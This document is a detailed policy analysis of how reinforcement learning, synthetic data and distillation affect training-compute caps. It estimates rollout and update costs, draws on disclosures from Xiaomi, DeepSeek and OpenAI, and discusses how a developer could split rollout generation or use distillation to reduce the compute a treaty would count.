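To update the model, the training program usually compares the rollouts for one task with each other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, each rollout's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The program then makes the tokens in the passing rollouts more likely and those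 in the failing ones less likely, which takes the usual 6N operations per token. If the trainer uses every token once, generation takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter, not counting scoring.

That quarter is a minimum, because developers often discard rollouts. If all 16 rollouts in a group pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. If the developer drops those groups, the model generates almost seven tokens for each one used in training, and generation rises to about 69% of the operations. Counting only the updates therefore misses a larger share of RL compute on harder tasks.

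### Why generation takes more chip time than its arithmetic suggests

Generating text leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce each token, the chip must read every active parameter from memory, along with stored intermediate results for the text so far. An H100 reads at most about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bytes, so reading it once takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 16 microseconds, so a chip generating one text at a time would spend only 0.3% of its time calculating.

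If the chip generates 64 texts at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and the share rises to about a fifth. But it must also read stored results for each text, and these grow with the text's length. An update is easier because the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, identifies memory speed as the main limit on generation.

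Uneven answer lengths make this worse in a synchronous system, where the update waits for every rollout. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the answers in a batch finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123. In a synchronous system, most of the chips' capacity would be idle for those last 90 seconds. Answers also tend to get longer as the model learns to reason. In one run in *History Rhymes* (2025), the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

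When a language model does the grading, according to *RollPacker* (2025), rollouts take 71% of the time, grading 7% and updates 22%. Other measurements vary with the length of the answers and the design of the system:

| Source | Setting | Rollouts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Short answers from a commercial service; longer reasoning | 49%; 58% of step time |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-parameter model, first 20 steps | 58–71% of step time |
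| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of resources |
| *RollPacker* | Language model as grader | 71% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% (mathematics), 84% (code) |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The most useful figures for a regulator are newer and come from a much larger run. The Chinese company Xiaomi published *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models, in October. For the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, rollouts took 43.8% of the RL cost, updates 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Xiaomi's system is asynchronous. Instead of making the trainer wait for slow rollouts, it interrupts them and resumes them in the next step, so the generating chips always have a full batch.

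Rollouts and updates therefore take the same amount of chip time, although updates need about three times as much arithmetic if the trainer uses every token. Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges gave nearly the same result, with generation taking about 45% of the combined chip time. The 90% figures describe systems that waste a lot of time, and a developer with a reason to economise can probably reduce generation's share to about half.

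The compute used for grading may grow. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats scoring time as negligible, which is fair for a reward model that reads each rollout once. But Xiaomi's graders are agents that compare the 16 solutions to a task and reward the better ones among those that pass. This grading is also inference, and counting only the updates leaves it out.

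### Where the rollouts can run

Updates need fast links between chips because each chip holds part of the model or of the batch, and the chips have to combine their results at every step before any can continue. A rollout needs only a copy of the model and a task, and its output is mostly text. Machines generating different rollouts never have to communicate with each other.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for distributed training, ran RL on a 32-billion-parameter model using volunteers' computers around the world. Trusted central machines updated the model, while the volunteers' machines, some with consumer-grade chips, generated the rollouts and supplied most of the compute. After each update, the trainer published the new parameters through relay servers over ordinary web connections. Volunteers could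 join or leave at any time. Because the company couldn't trust them, each volunteer's machine attached to its rollouts a short proof that it had used the right model. The proofs slowed generation by about 1%, and checking them was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

RL tolerates the delay because rollouts can be slightly out of date. Xiaomi accepts rollouts from parameters up to four updates old. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that their system worked best when the trainer could run up to eight steps ahead of the generating machines.

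Sending the parameters also takes little time compared with an RL step, even for a large model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi generates rollouts with most of them at 4 bits, or about 510 billion bytes in total. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty treats linked servers as one cluster, would carry that in under three minutes. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for this model, and the published timeline covers 30 steps. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a step therefore took roughly 29,000 to 58,000 chip-hours, or 6 to 12 hours on 5,000 chips.

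A violator might split the work among small sites. A server with eight H100s has 640 billion bytes of memory, enough for the 4-bit model with some room left over. Assuming the same prices, the rollouts for Xiaomi's run took about 380,000 to 760,000 chip-hours. The draft treaty lets anyone run up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 11 to 22 sites of that size could supply those chip-hours in three months. The real number would be higher, because such small sites would be less efficient than Xiaomi's cluster. The arrangement would break the rules, since the draft counts chips working on the same job as one group. But an inspector would have to recognise that the sites were sharing a job without fast links between them as evidence.

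This has limits. Agents that work with screenshots can accumulate gigabytes of images in one rollout, and a trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on consumer hardware. The updates in Xiaomi's run used as much compute as the rollouts and would still need a large, closely linked cluster. A cluster limit therefore restricts RL updates much more than rollouts.

### What developers have disclosed

Few companies publish absolute figures for RL compute. DeepSeek used about 100,000 H800 chip-hours for RL on R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links, made for the Chinese market. At 5 to 20% utilisation, the run took about 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would have cost $150,000 to $300,000 at the prices used above.

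When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said the model had used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. In July, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing RL compute about as large as pretraining compute. Neither company gave a total.

Xiaomi's disclosure is the most detailed and makes an independent count possible. Each RL step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens of training text. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters (N). At 8N FLOP per token for generation and updates together, 30 steps come to between 2.7 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6N rule, so RL used less than 0.5% as much compute.

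| Model | Date | What the developer disclosed | RL compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | More than 10× o1 | Not disclosed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | A chart without absolute numbers | About equal |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | $0.9 million, tokens per step | About 0.2–0.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | $2.6 million, tokens per step | About 0.4–0.5% |

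The percentages for the two MiMo models are estimated from token counts, and the bill suggests they are too low. At those prices, $2.6 million buys about 0.9 to 1.7 million chip-hours. At 5% utilisation, the low end of what Denain and Wu assume for RL, those chip-hours would provide 1.5 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly four to eleven times the token-based estimate. The two estimates would agree only if utilisation were around 1%.

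Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. The 2N and 6N rules leave out part of the work on very long texts, and Xiaomi's ran to as many as a million tokens. The count also leaves out grading, discarded rollouts and time lost to crashes, and nobody outside Xiaomi knows what it paid per chip-hour. The gap matters for enforcement because the draft treaty caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. An inspector would find Xiaomi's run well under the cap if they worked from the tokens, but over it if they worked from the bill.

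OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer choosing RL over pretraining. Previous GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice with illustrative figures. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, perhaps $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training on top of only $20 million of pretraining could reach the same performance. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the size of the saving depends on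 the test.

Post-training GPT-4.5 itself might have produced an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do this, or didn't do it at scale, because RL needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and because good tasks take time to build. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models were better at coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as a disaster.

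Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, which would use up the training budget within about a year. It therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Not every developer has reached that point. According to Xiaomi's figures, one of the strongest open models still used far less compute for RL than for pretraining a year after the forecast.

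### How capability grows with RL compute

Xiaomi's run also gives a direct measure of how much a small amount of RL can improve a model. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, the Pro model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and the smaller Flash model from 48.7 to 65.7. After RL, Flash scored higher than Pro had before RL, although Flash had received a little over half as much pretraining compute. However, the previous Pro model had scored 19.0, so most of the improvement between Pro generations came before RL began. Scores and token use also tended to rise together, so some of the gain from RL came from the models learning to use more compute on each task.

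With the help of RL, Flash could match Pro, the larger model, on everyday office and coding tasks, but Pro kept a wide lead on the hardest cybersecurity tests. On ExploitBench, which measures progress in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Pro scored 47.9 and Flash 25.3.

For a systematic answer, Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta at the time, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held out 1,000 others as a test. The gain in pass rate followed an S-curve:

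share of the available gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The total gain runs from the pass rate before RL to a ceiling, which the model approaches but doesn't pass. When the largest run was extended to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results were close to the forecast from a curve fitted to the first 50,000.

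The curve flattens quickly. In one set of runs B was about 2, which means that quadrupling the compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of its available gain. At ten times C_mid the model has made 99% of the gain, and another tenfold increase adds less than a percentage point. Most changes to the method altered how fast the model approached the ceiling. A few raised the ceiling, including larger batches, longer rollouts and a fix to numerical precision, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

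Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, also found saturation. Over about 120,000 chip-hours with three small models, they varied the number of rollouts per problem, the number of problems per batch and the number of updates. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose, but only up to a point. In one setting they tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem and found no improvement beyond 512. They argue that saturation is expected when the model and the set of problems stay fixed, just as a larger model doesn't help for long without more data.

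Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's own charts. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 showed 100 times more RL compute raising the score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. A second chart showed 100 times more inference compute raising it from about 20% to 80%. The score rose about half as fast with RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more of it. The launch chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord also observes that o3, which used ten times more RL compute than o1, needs about a third as many tokens to reach a given score, so the extra RL compute was worth about three times more reasoning.

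Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Estimates by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that 100 times more training compute has about the same effect as 1,000 times more inference, which on Ord's numbers is equivalent to 1,000,000 times more RL compute. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute would then correspond to a thousandfold increase in RL compute.

Ord attributes these poor returns to how little RL teaches per unit of compute. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that RL cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a 10,000-token rollout graded pass or fail provides at most one bit of information. The low information rate is a reason to expect slow learning, but it doesn't measure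 how useful each bit is. Finer grading like Xiaomi's also gets more out of each rollout.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes four times more compute, while Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% on the test takes 10,000 times more. Part of the difference comes from what the percentages refer to. For Khatri and colleagues, 100% is the ceiling for one model on one set of problems, which may be a pass rate of 61%. For Ord, it is a perfect score, and OpenAI could change the tasks, the method and the underlying model between o1 and o3. Plausibly, performance in each run rises steeply along an S-curve and then levels off, and developers move to a higher curve by finding new tasks, a better method or a larger model. A line through many such curves would be much shallower than any one of them. Ord's slope also rests on one company's charts and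 mostly on one mathematics test.

A newer study of much simpler systems supports this reading. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, using from 10^14 to 10^19 FLOP of compute. They measured skill with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, by having two agents play the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means beating an agent trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. The best agent at 10^19 FLOP set a new record in Craftax, in line with the forecast.

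Skill in these games kept rising over several orders of magnitude of compute, whereas it levelled off in the language-model studies. The games generate new levels endlessly, the Elo scale has no maximum, and Zheng and colleagues increased model size by a factor of about 2.7 for each tenfold increase in compute. Progress in Craftax was uneven, with the best model size sometimes falling as compute grew, so they doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. A regulator should be wary of applying a slope measured on one kind of task to another.

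Epoch AI's tenfold saving and Ord's thousandfold compute requirement describe different parts of the curve. The saving came from introducing a new method that started from almost no RL compute, and Ord agrees that the early gains added almost nothing to total compute. If RL takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL adds less than 10% to the total. Once RL equals pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains will no longer take so little extra compute.

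### What caps on pretraining and on updates would restrain

If a cap counted only pretraining, a developer could use RL to match the performance of about ten times as much pretraining with little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining with 10^24 FLOP and adding 10^23 of RL gives roughly the performance of 10^25 FLOP of pretraining with little RL. Ord estimates that the next order of magnitude takes a thousand times more RL, or 10^26 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, that would keep about 32,000 H100s busy for a year and cost $400 million to $850 million. No developer would choose this if it could pretrain a larger model, but a cap on pretraining removes that option, and the chips needed are only about 2% of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

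The S-curves suggest that a developer would run out of useful tasks, or reach the ceiling of its base model, long before it had spent 10^26 FLOP, so chips are probably not the main obstacle. This is the best argument that a pretraining cap still has an effect, because the cap limits how good the base model can be, and the results from Meta and Xiaomi both suggest that a better base model gets further with RL. But the language-model experiments that found ceilings used small models. 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a much larger one, and nobody has published the ceiling for a model trained at the cap.

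A cap that also counts updates, such as the draft treaty's 10^23 FLOP for post-training, closes much of this gap, but it allows more training than it seems to. R1-Zero's RL would have fitted under it. For a model with 42 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for updates on about 400 billion tokens, or between 107 and 147 steps of the size Xiaomi used, and Xiaomi ran 30. Since the draft treats further training of an existing model as post-training, today's strongest open models could be put through several more runs like Xiaomi's, though only with approval and monitoring.

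The share of compute that a count of updates misses depends on the developer. With Xiaomi's method, the count includes about three-quarters of the arithmetic but less than half of the cost. Whether a rule also counts the rollouts depends on how it defines training, and adding them at 2N per token would cut the number of permitted steps by a quarter. The count misses more if the developer trains on fewer rollouts than it generates. If it generates 100 attempts at each task and trains only on the best one, the updates take 6N for each token used in training and the generation takes 200N, so a cap on updates would cover only 3% of the operations. The studies above did not test how well a model learns from such a small selection. But the developer could use almost all its compute to find good examples, and a cap on updates would not limit that compute.

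## Judging what training data written by models adds

A developer that has a model attempt each task 100 times and trains on the best attempt is already producing synthetic data. The improvement ends up in the model's parameters, so users get it without the model having to reason at length each time. How far this weakens a cap on training compute depends on where the capability in the data comes from. If a stronger model wrote the data, the capability came from an earlier and usually larger training run. If the model wrote its own data, the improvement has to come from something else, usually a checker or a lot of extra reasoning.

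### Where the new capability comes from

In the mildest use of synthetic data, a model rewrites messy web pages as clean articles or questions and answers. The facts still come from the people who wrote the pages, but the next model learns them from fewer tokens. In *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model rephrased a noisy collection of web text. Small models trained on the rephrased text together with the original learned about three times faster.

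In distillation, by contrast, the capability comes from another model. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes it as prompting one model and training another on the outputs. Researchers call the first the teacher and the second the student. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the student's developer chooses what to ask and how often, so it can concentrate on the skills it wants. If the teacher's parameters are public, the developer can also copy the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone.

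A model can also learn from its own checked reasoning. It attempts many problems, a checker keeps the attempts that succeed, and the model trains on those. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues did this with a 6-billion-parameter model and a set of common-sense questions. The model reached 72.5%, against 60% when it trained on the answers alone, and nearly matched a model 30 times larger. Training on the selected attempts helps because the model learns to do reliably what it could previously do only sometimes. A developer can increase the gain by letting the model reason for much longer when it writes the data than when people use it.

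Finally, a model or an ordinary program can generate the tasks. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024, learned geometry from 100 million artificial theorems and proofs. A program drew random figures and deduced what followed from them, so every proof was correct. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. New tasks like these could also delay the point at which reinforcement learning levels off.

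| Data | Where the new capability comes from | Where most of the extra compute goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | The original text, in a form that is easier to learn | Generating the new version |
| A stronger model's answers | The teacher | The teacher's training, already paid for |
| The model's own checked reasoning | The checker, and more reasoning than the student will need | Attempts that the developer discards |
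| Generated tasks | The rules or program that decide what counts as correct | Writing, checking and solving the tasks |

### What a student gains from a stronger teacher

Distillation gives large gains for very little training compute. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from about 59,000, collected answers with full reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. According to CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model*, the training took 26 minutes and cost less than $50. It ran on 16 H100s, or about 6 × 10^18 FLOP at 25% utilisation. The monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty is more than a thousand times higher.

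The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 50%. It reached 57% when the software made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

The student was already a strong model, though. It was one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which the company had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train s1's base model from scratch under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

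DeepSeek used distillation on a larger scale when it released R1, with about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, training on them raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model scored 47% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 73% when trained on the 800,000 examples instead, compared with 80% for R1.

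So a student can get most of the benefit of a teacher's reinforcement learning without repeating it. This matters more now because, according to Hindustan Times, American developers spend over half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, is a better test of what a developer could do under a cap, since Microsoft trained it from scratch. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the proposed limit. Microsoft also disclosed how much of the training text was written by models, which few developers do. About 40% of the tokens were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages. Microsoft generated only about 290 billion tokens of each and reused them, repeating the synthetic ones nearly 14 times.

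Much of phi-4's synthetic training text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%), so a model trained on another model's output can surpass it on some skills. Microsoft had filtered the data, for example by running generated code to see if it worked. But a small model can learn methods much more easily than it can store facts, and on short factual questions phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%.

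A student model's size may also limit which skills it can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

### The loop of amplifying and distilling

A developer without a stronger teacher can make one by giving its own model more time. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested a version of this idea, called expert iteration, on Hex, the game that Jones later used to compare training with search. The expert was a tree search guided by a neural network. The network learned to imitate the expert's moves, and the improved network then guided a stronger search. The finished program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

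DeepMind used the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it described in 2017. Ord explains the steps:

1. The starting network, M0, had random parameters. For any position it gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.
2. DeepMind amplified M0 with a tree search that called it about 1,600 times for each move, and had this stronger player play 25,000 games against itself.
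3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of each game. This produced M1, which played better than M0 without search, though not as well as M0 with it.
4. The search then used M1, and the cycle started again.

Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to zero. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

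Almost all the compute went into playing the games. DeepMind's paper reports that the three-day run used 4.9 million games and 700,000 updates, each on 2,048 positions. Assuming 200 moves per game, the games needed about 1.6 trillion calls to the network. The updates covered 1.4 billion positions, each requiring about as much arithmetic as three calls, so they made up around 0.3% of the total. A cap that counted only updates would have left out nearly all of the run's compute.

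(Ord assigns the 4.9 million games to the 40-day run and works out that it had 1,960 rounds. DeepMind gives 29 million games for the longer run, which makes about 1,200 rounds, and about 200 for the shorter one.)

Ord suggests that the same loop might work for language models. A developer would have a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, train a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. He thinks this could credibly raise a model's general ability, not just its skill at one kind of task.

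A rough calculation shows how much of this a cap on updates would allow. It uses the 91-billion-parameter model that 10^24 FLOP can train, and assumes that each round uses as many examples as DeepSeek's distillation, that an example averages 5,000 tokens, and that the developer keeps one attempt in 100.

| | FLOP per round | Rounds before reaching 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2.2 × 10^21 | 45 |
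| Generation | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

Forty-five rounds of generation would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap on pretraining. At 10% utilisation, this would occupy about 1,000 H100s for a year and cost roughly $14 million to $28 million. A large developer could easily afford that, but a single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about 60 years.

Ord says it is not at all clear that the loop would work for language models. Gains might stop after a few rounds, each student might need more parameters than the last, the rounds might take too long, or the engineering might take years.

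AlphaGo Zero itself shows one limit of distillation, because 40 days of it did not give the network most of the strength that search adds. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the same network with search. On the usual Elo scale, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

### Why the loop needs a reliable checker

In Go the rules say who won, so every game gives the network new and correct information. A language model needs something to play the same part. If the student reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data, then after each round

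odds of a right answer = previous odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. After one round of training on the accepted answers, the model is right 83% of the time, and after two rounds 99%. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the model's accuracy doesn't change. If it accepts convincing wrong answers more often than right ones, the model gets worse with every round.

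Real checkers tend to miss the same mistakes each time. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time, makes an error that the checker always misses 5% of the time, and makes errors that the checker always catches the other 75% of the time. After one round, the model is right 80% of the time, and the undetected error has grown from 5% to 20% of its answers. Further rounds don't help. If the developer then uses those answers to build harder tasks, the error spreads to those tasks.

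A proof checker such as Lean verifies proofs almost as reliably as Go's rules determine who won a game, as long as the formal statement matches the problem. Software tests are less reliable, since a program can pass them and still be wrong. For essays, Ord suggests having a model edit each one several times and keeping those that seem most original and free of errors. Another model judges the essays, and it may have the same blind spots as the writer.

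The gains may run out quickly even with a good checker. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Google's PaLM 2 models generated solutions to mathematics and programming problems and were then trained on the correct ones, over several rounds. This worked better than training on solutions written by people. But on programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds made the models worse, probably because the models had overfitted to a small set of problems. Newer models may benefit from more rounds.

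### Whether models degrade on their own output

Repeated training on generated text can badly degrade a model when nothing checks the text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for that data, trained the next copy on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A model rarely generates the unusual things in its training data, so the next generation is trained on fewer of them, and eventually they disappear.

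This happened because each generation's text replaced the last. In a variant where Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the model got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything, adding each generation's text to the pool. In a simple statistical model, where replacing the data makes the error grow steadily with each generation, accumulating it gives

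error after n generations = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds about 1.64. At generation i, the new text makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its errors have less and less effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in a similar simplified setting that having even 1% synthetic data can keep the error from falling below a certain level, however large the dataset grows.

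None of these experiments separated good text from bad. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games for hundreds of rounds without collapsing, because the result of every game corrected it. Models generated or rewrote more than half of phi-4's training tokens, but Microsoft filtered that text and mixed it with human writing. Model collapse is therefore a serious risk for a careless developer, but a regulator shouldn't count on it to make a compute cap work.

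### How cheap the data has become

Writing the data takes little compute if the developer keeps most of it. The 91-billion-parameter model needs about 1.8 trillion tokens. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters, the same number as gpt-oss-120b, could generate them with about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the training run's compute. At 10% utilisation, 16 H100s would finish in about four and a half months, for $80,000 to $155,000. If the developer keeps only one token in 50, writing the data takes nearly as many FLOP as the training run.

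The chips for this job can also have low peak speeds. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within US export limits. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), it runs inference 20% faster than the H100 but is much slower at training, and developers use such chips to generate synthetic data. Its peak speed is only about 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 0.15 H100-equivalents. Under a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents, someone could link 107 H20s without monitoring and generate text about as fast as 128 H100s. The H20s would finish the job above in 17 days.

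Ruiloba Portilla argues that the 73-fold yearly fall in costs and the shrinking of models relative to the Chinchilla recipe make generation cheaper still. He cites de Vries's estimate that a model can usefully shrink to about 30% of its Chinchilla size. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that means a model with 27 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, instead of 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The smaller model uses less than a third of the compute per generated token but needs more than three times as much training text, some of which could be synthetic.

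These trends would make the loop affordable, but Ruiloba Portilla says his data can't show whether developers are running it, only that the preconditions are in place. A wish to serve customers cheaply would explain the small models just as well. The fall in cost also applies to a fixed level of ability, whereas data good enough to improve a leading model has to come from a system at least as good, running at its most expensive settings.

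### What distillation has been worth to Chinese developers

The best evidence of distillation's value at scale comes from China, where developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Anthropic's first detailed report, which Toner summarises, described three Chinese companies that used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A second report, in September 2026, described more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times. If each message had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 180 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the text on which Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

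Much of the copying concerned software. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges and focused on coding agents, while Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions. If Xiaomi did this, some of the large improvement in its models before reinforcement learning may have come from Claude, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

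IFP made the most explicit estimate of what distillation adds, as reported by ChinaTalk. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should put them about 13 months ahead. Based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, IFP calculates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same estimate as equivalent to four times as many chips. The figures agree because 16 times the compute is four doublings, and recovering half the gap equals two doublings, or four times the compute.

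Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says it could grow to about nine months. Anthropic, which sells the models that others copy, has suggested that American developers could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government blocked both distillation and access to chips. Because that figure covers both measures, it doesn't show the effect of distillation alone.

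These numbers are less solid than their agreement suggests, because they start from much the same measured gap. IFP also had little evidence for its estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than the public lead of seven months, because American companies hold back their best models, and that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months in total by following. Together these estimates would put China at least 15 months behind without those gains, but the compute gap predicts only 13, and the newsletter's summary gives 13 to 14.

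Followers also gain in ways other than distillation. They can buy training tasks more cheaply a few months later and read about methods that have already worked. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee, argues that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and can't fully explain China's progress.

Anyone setting a cap needs to know how much training compute distillation can replace. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators allow for distillation cutting training compute by up to a factor of ten. IFP's estimate implies a factor of about four, but it compares the total compute of different countries' developers, so it is only a loose guide to the reduction for a single training run.

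The compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold a year, but this trend doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from studies of pretraining. As a comment on the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out, such studies leave out distillation and post-training, so they understate how fast followers can catch up.

### The teachers that already exist

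A new cap would not remove existing models. The MIRI team counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and there are certainly more now. Any of them could write training data for a model below the cap.

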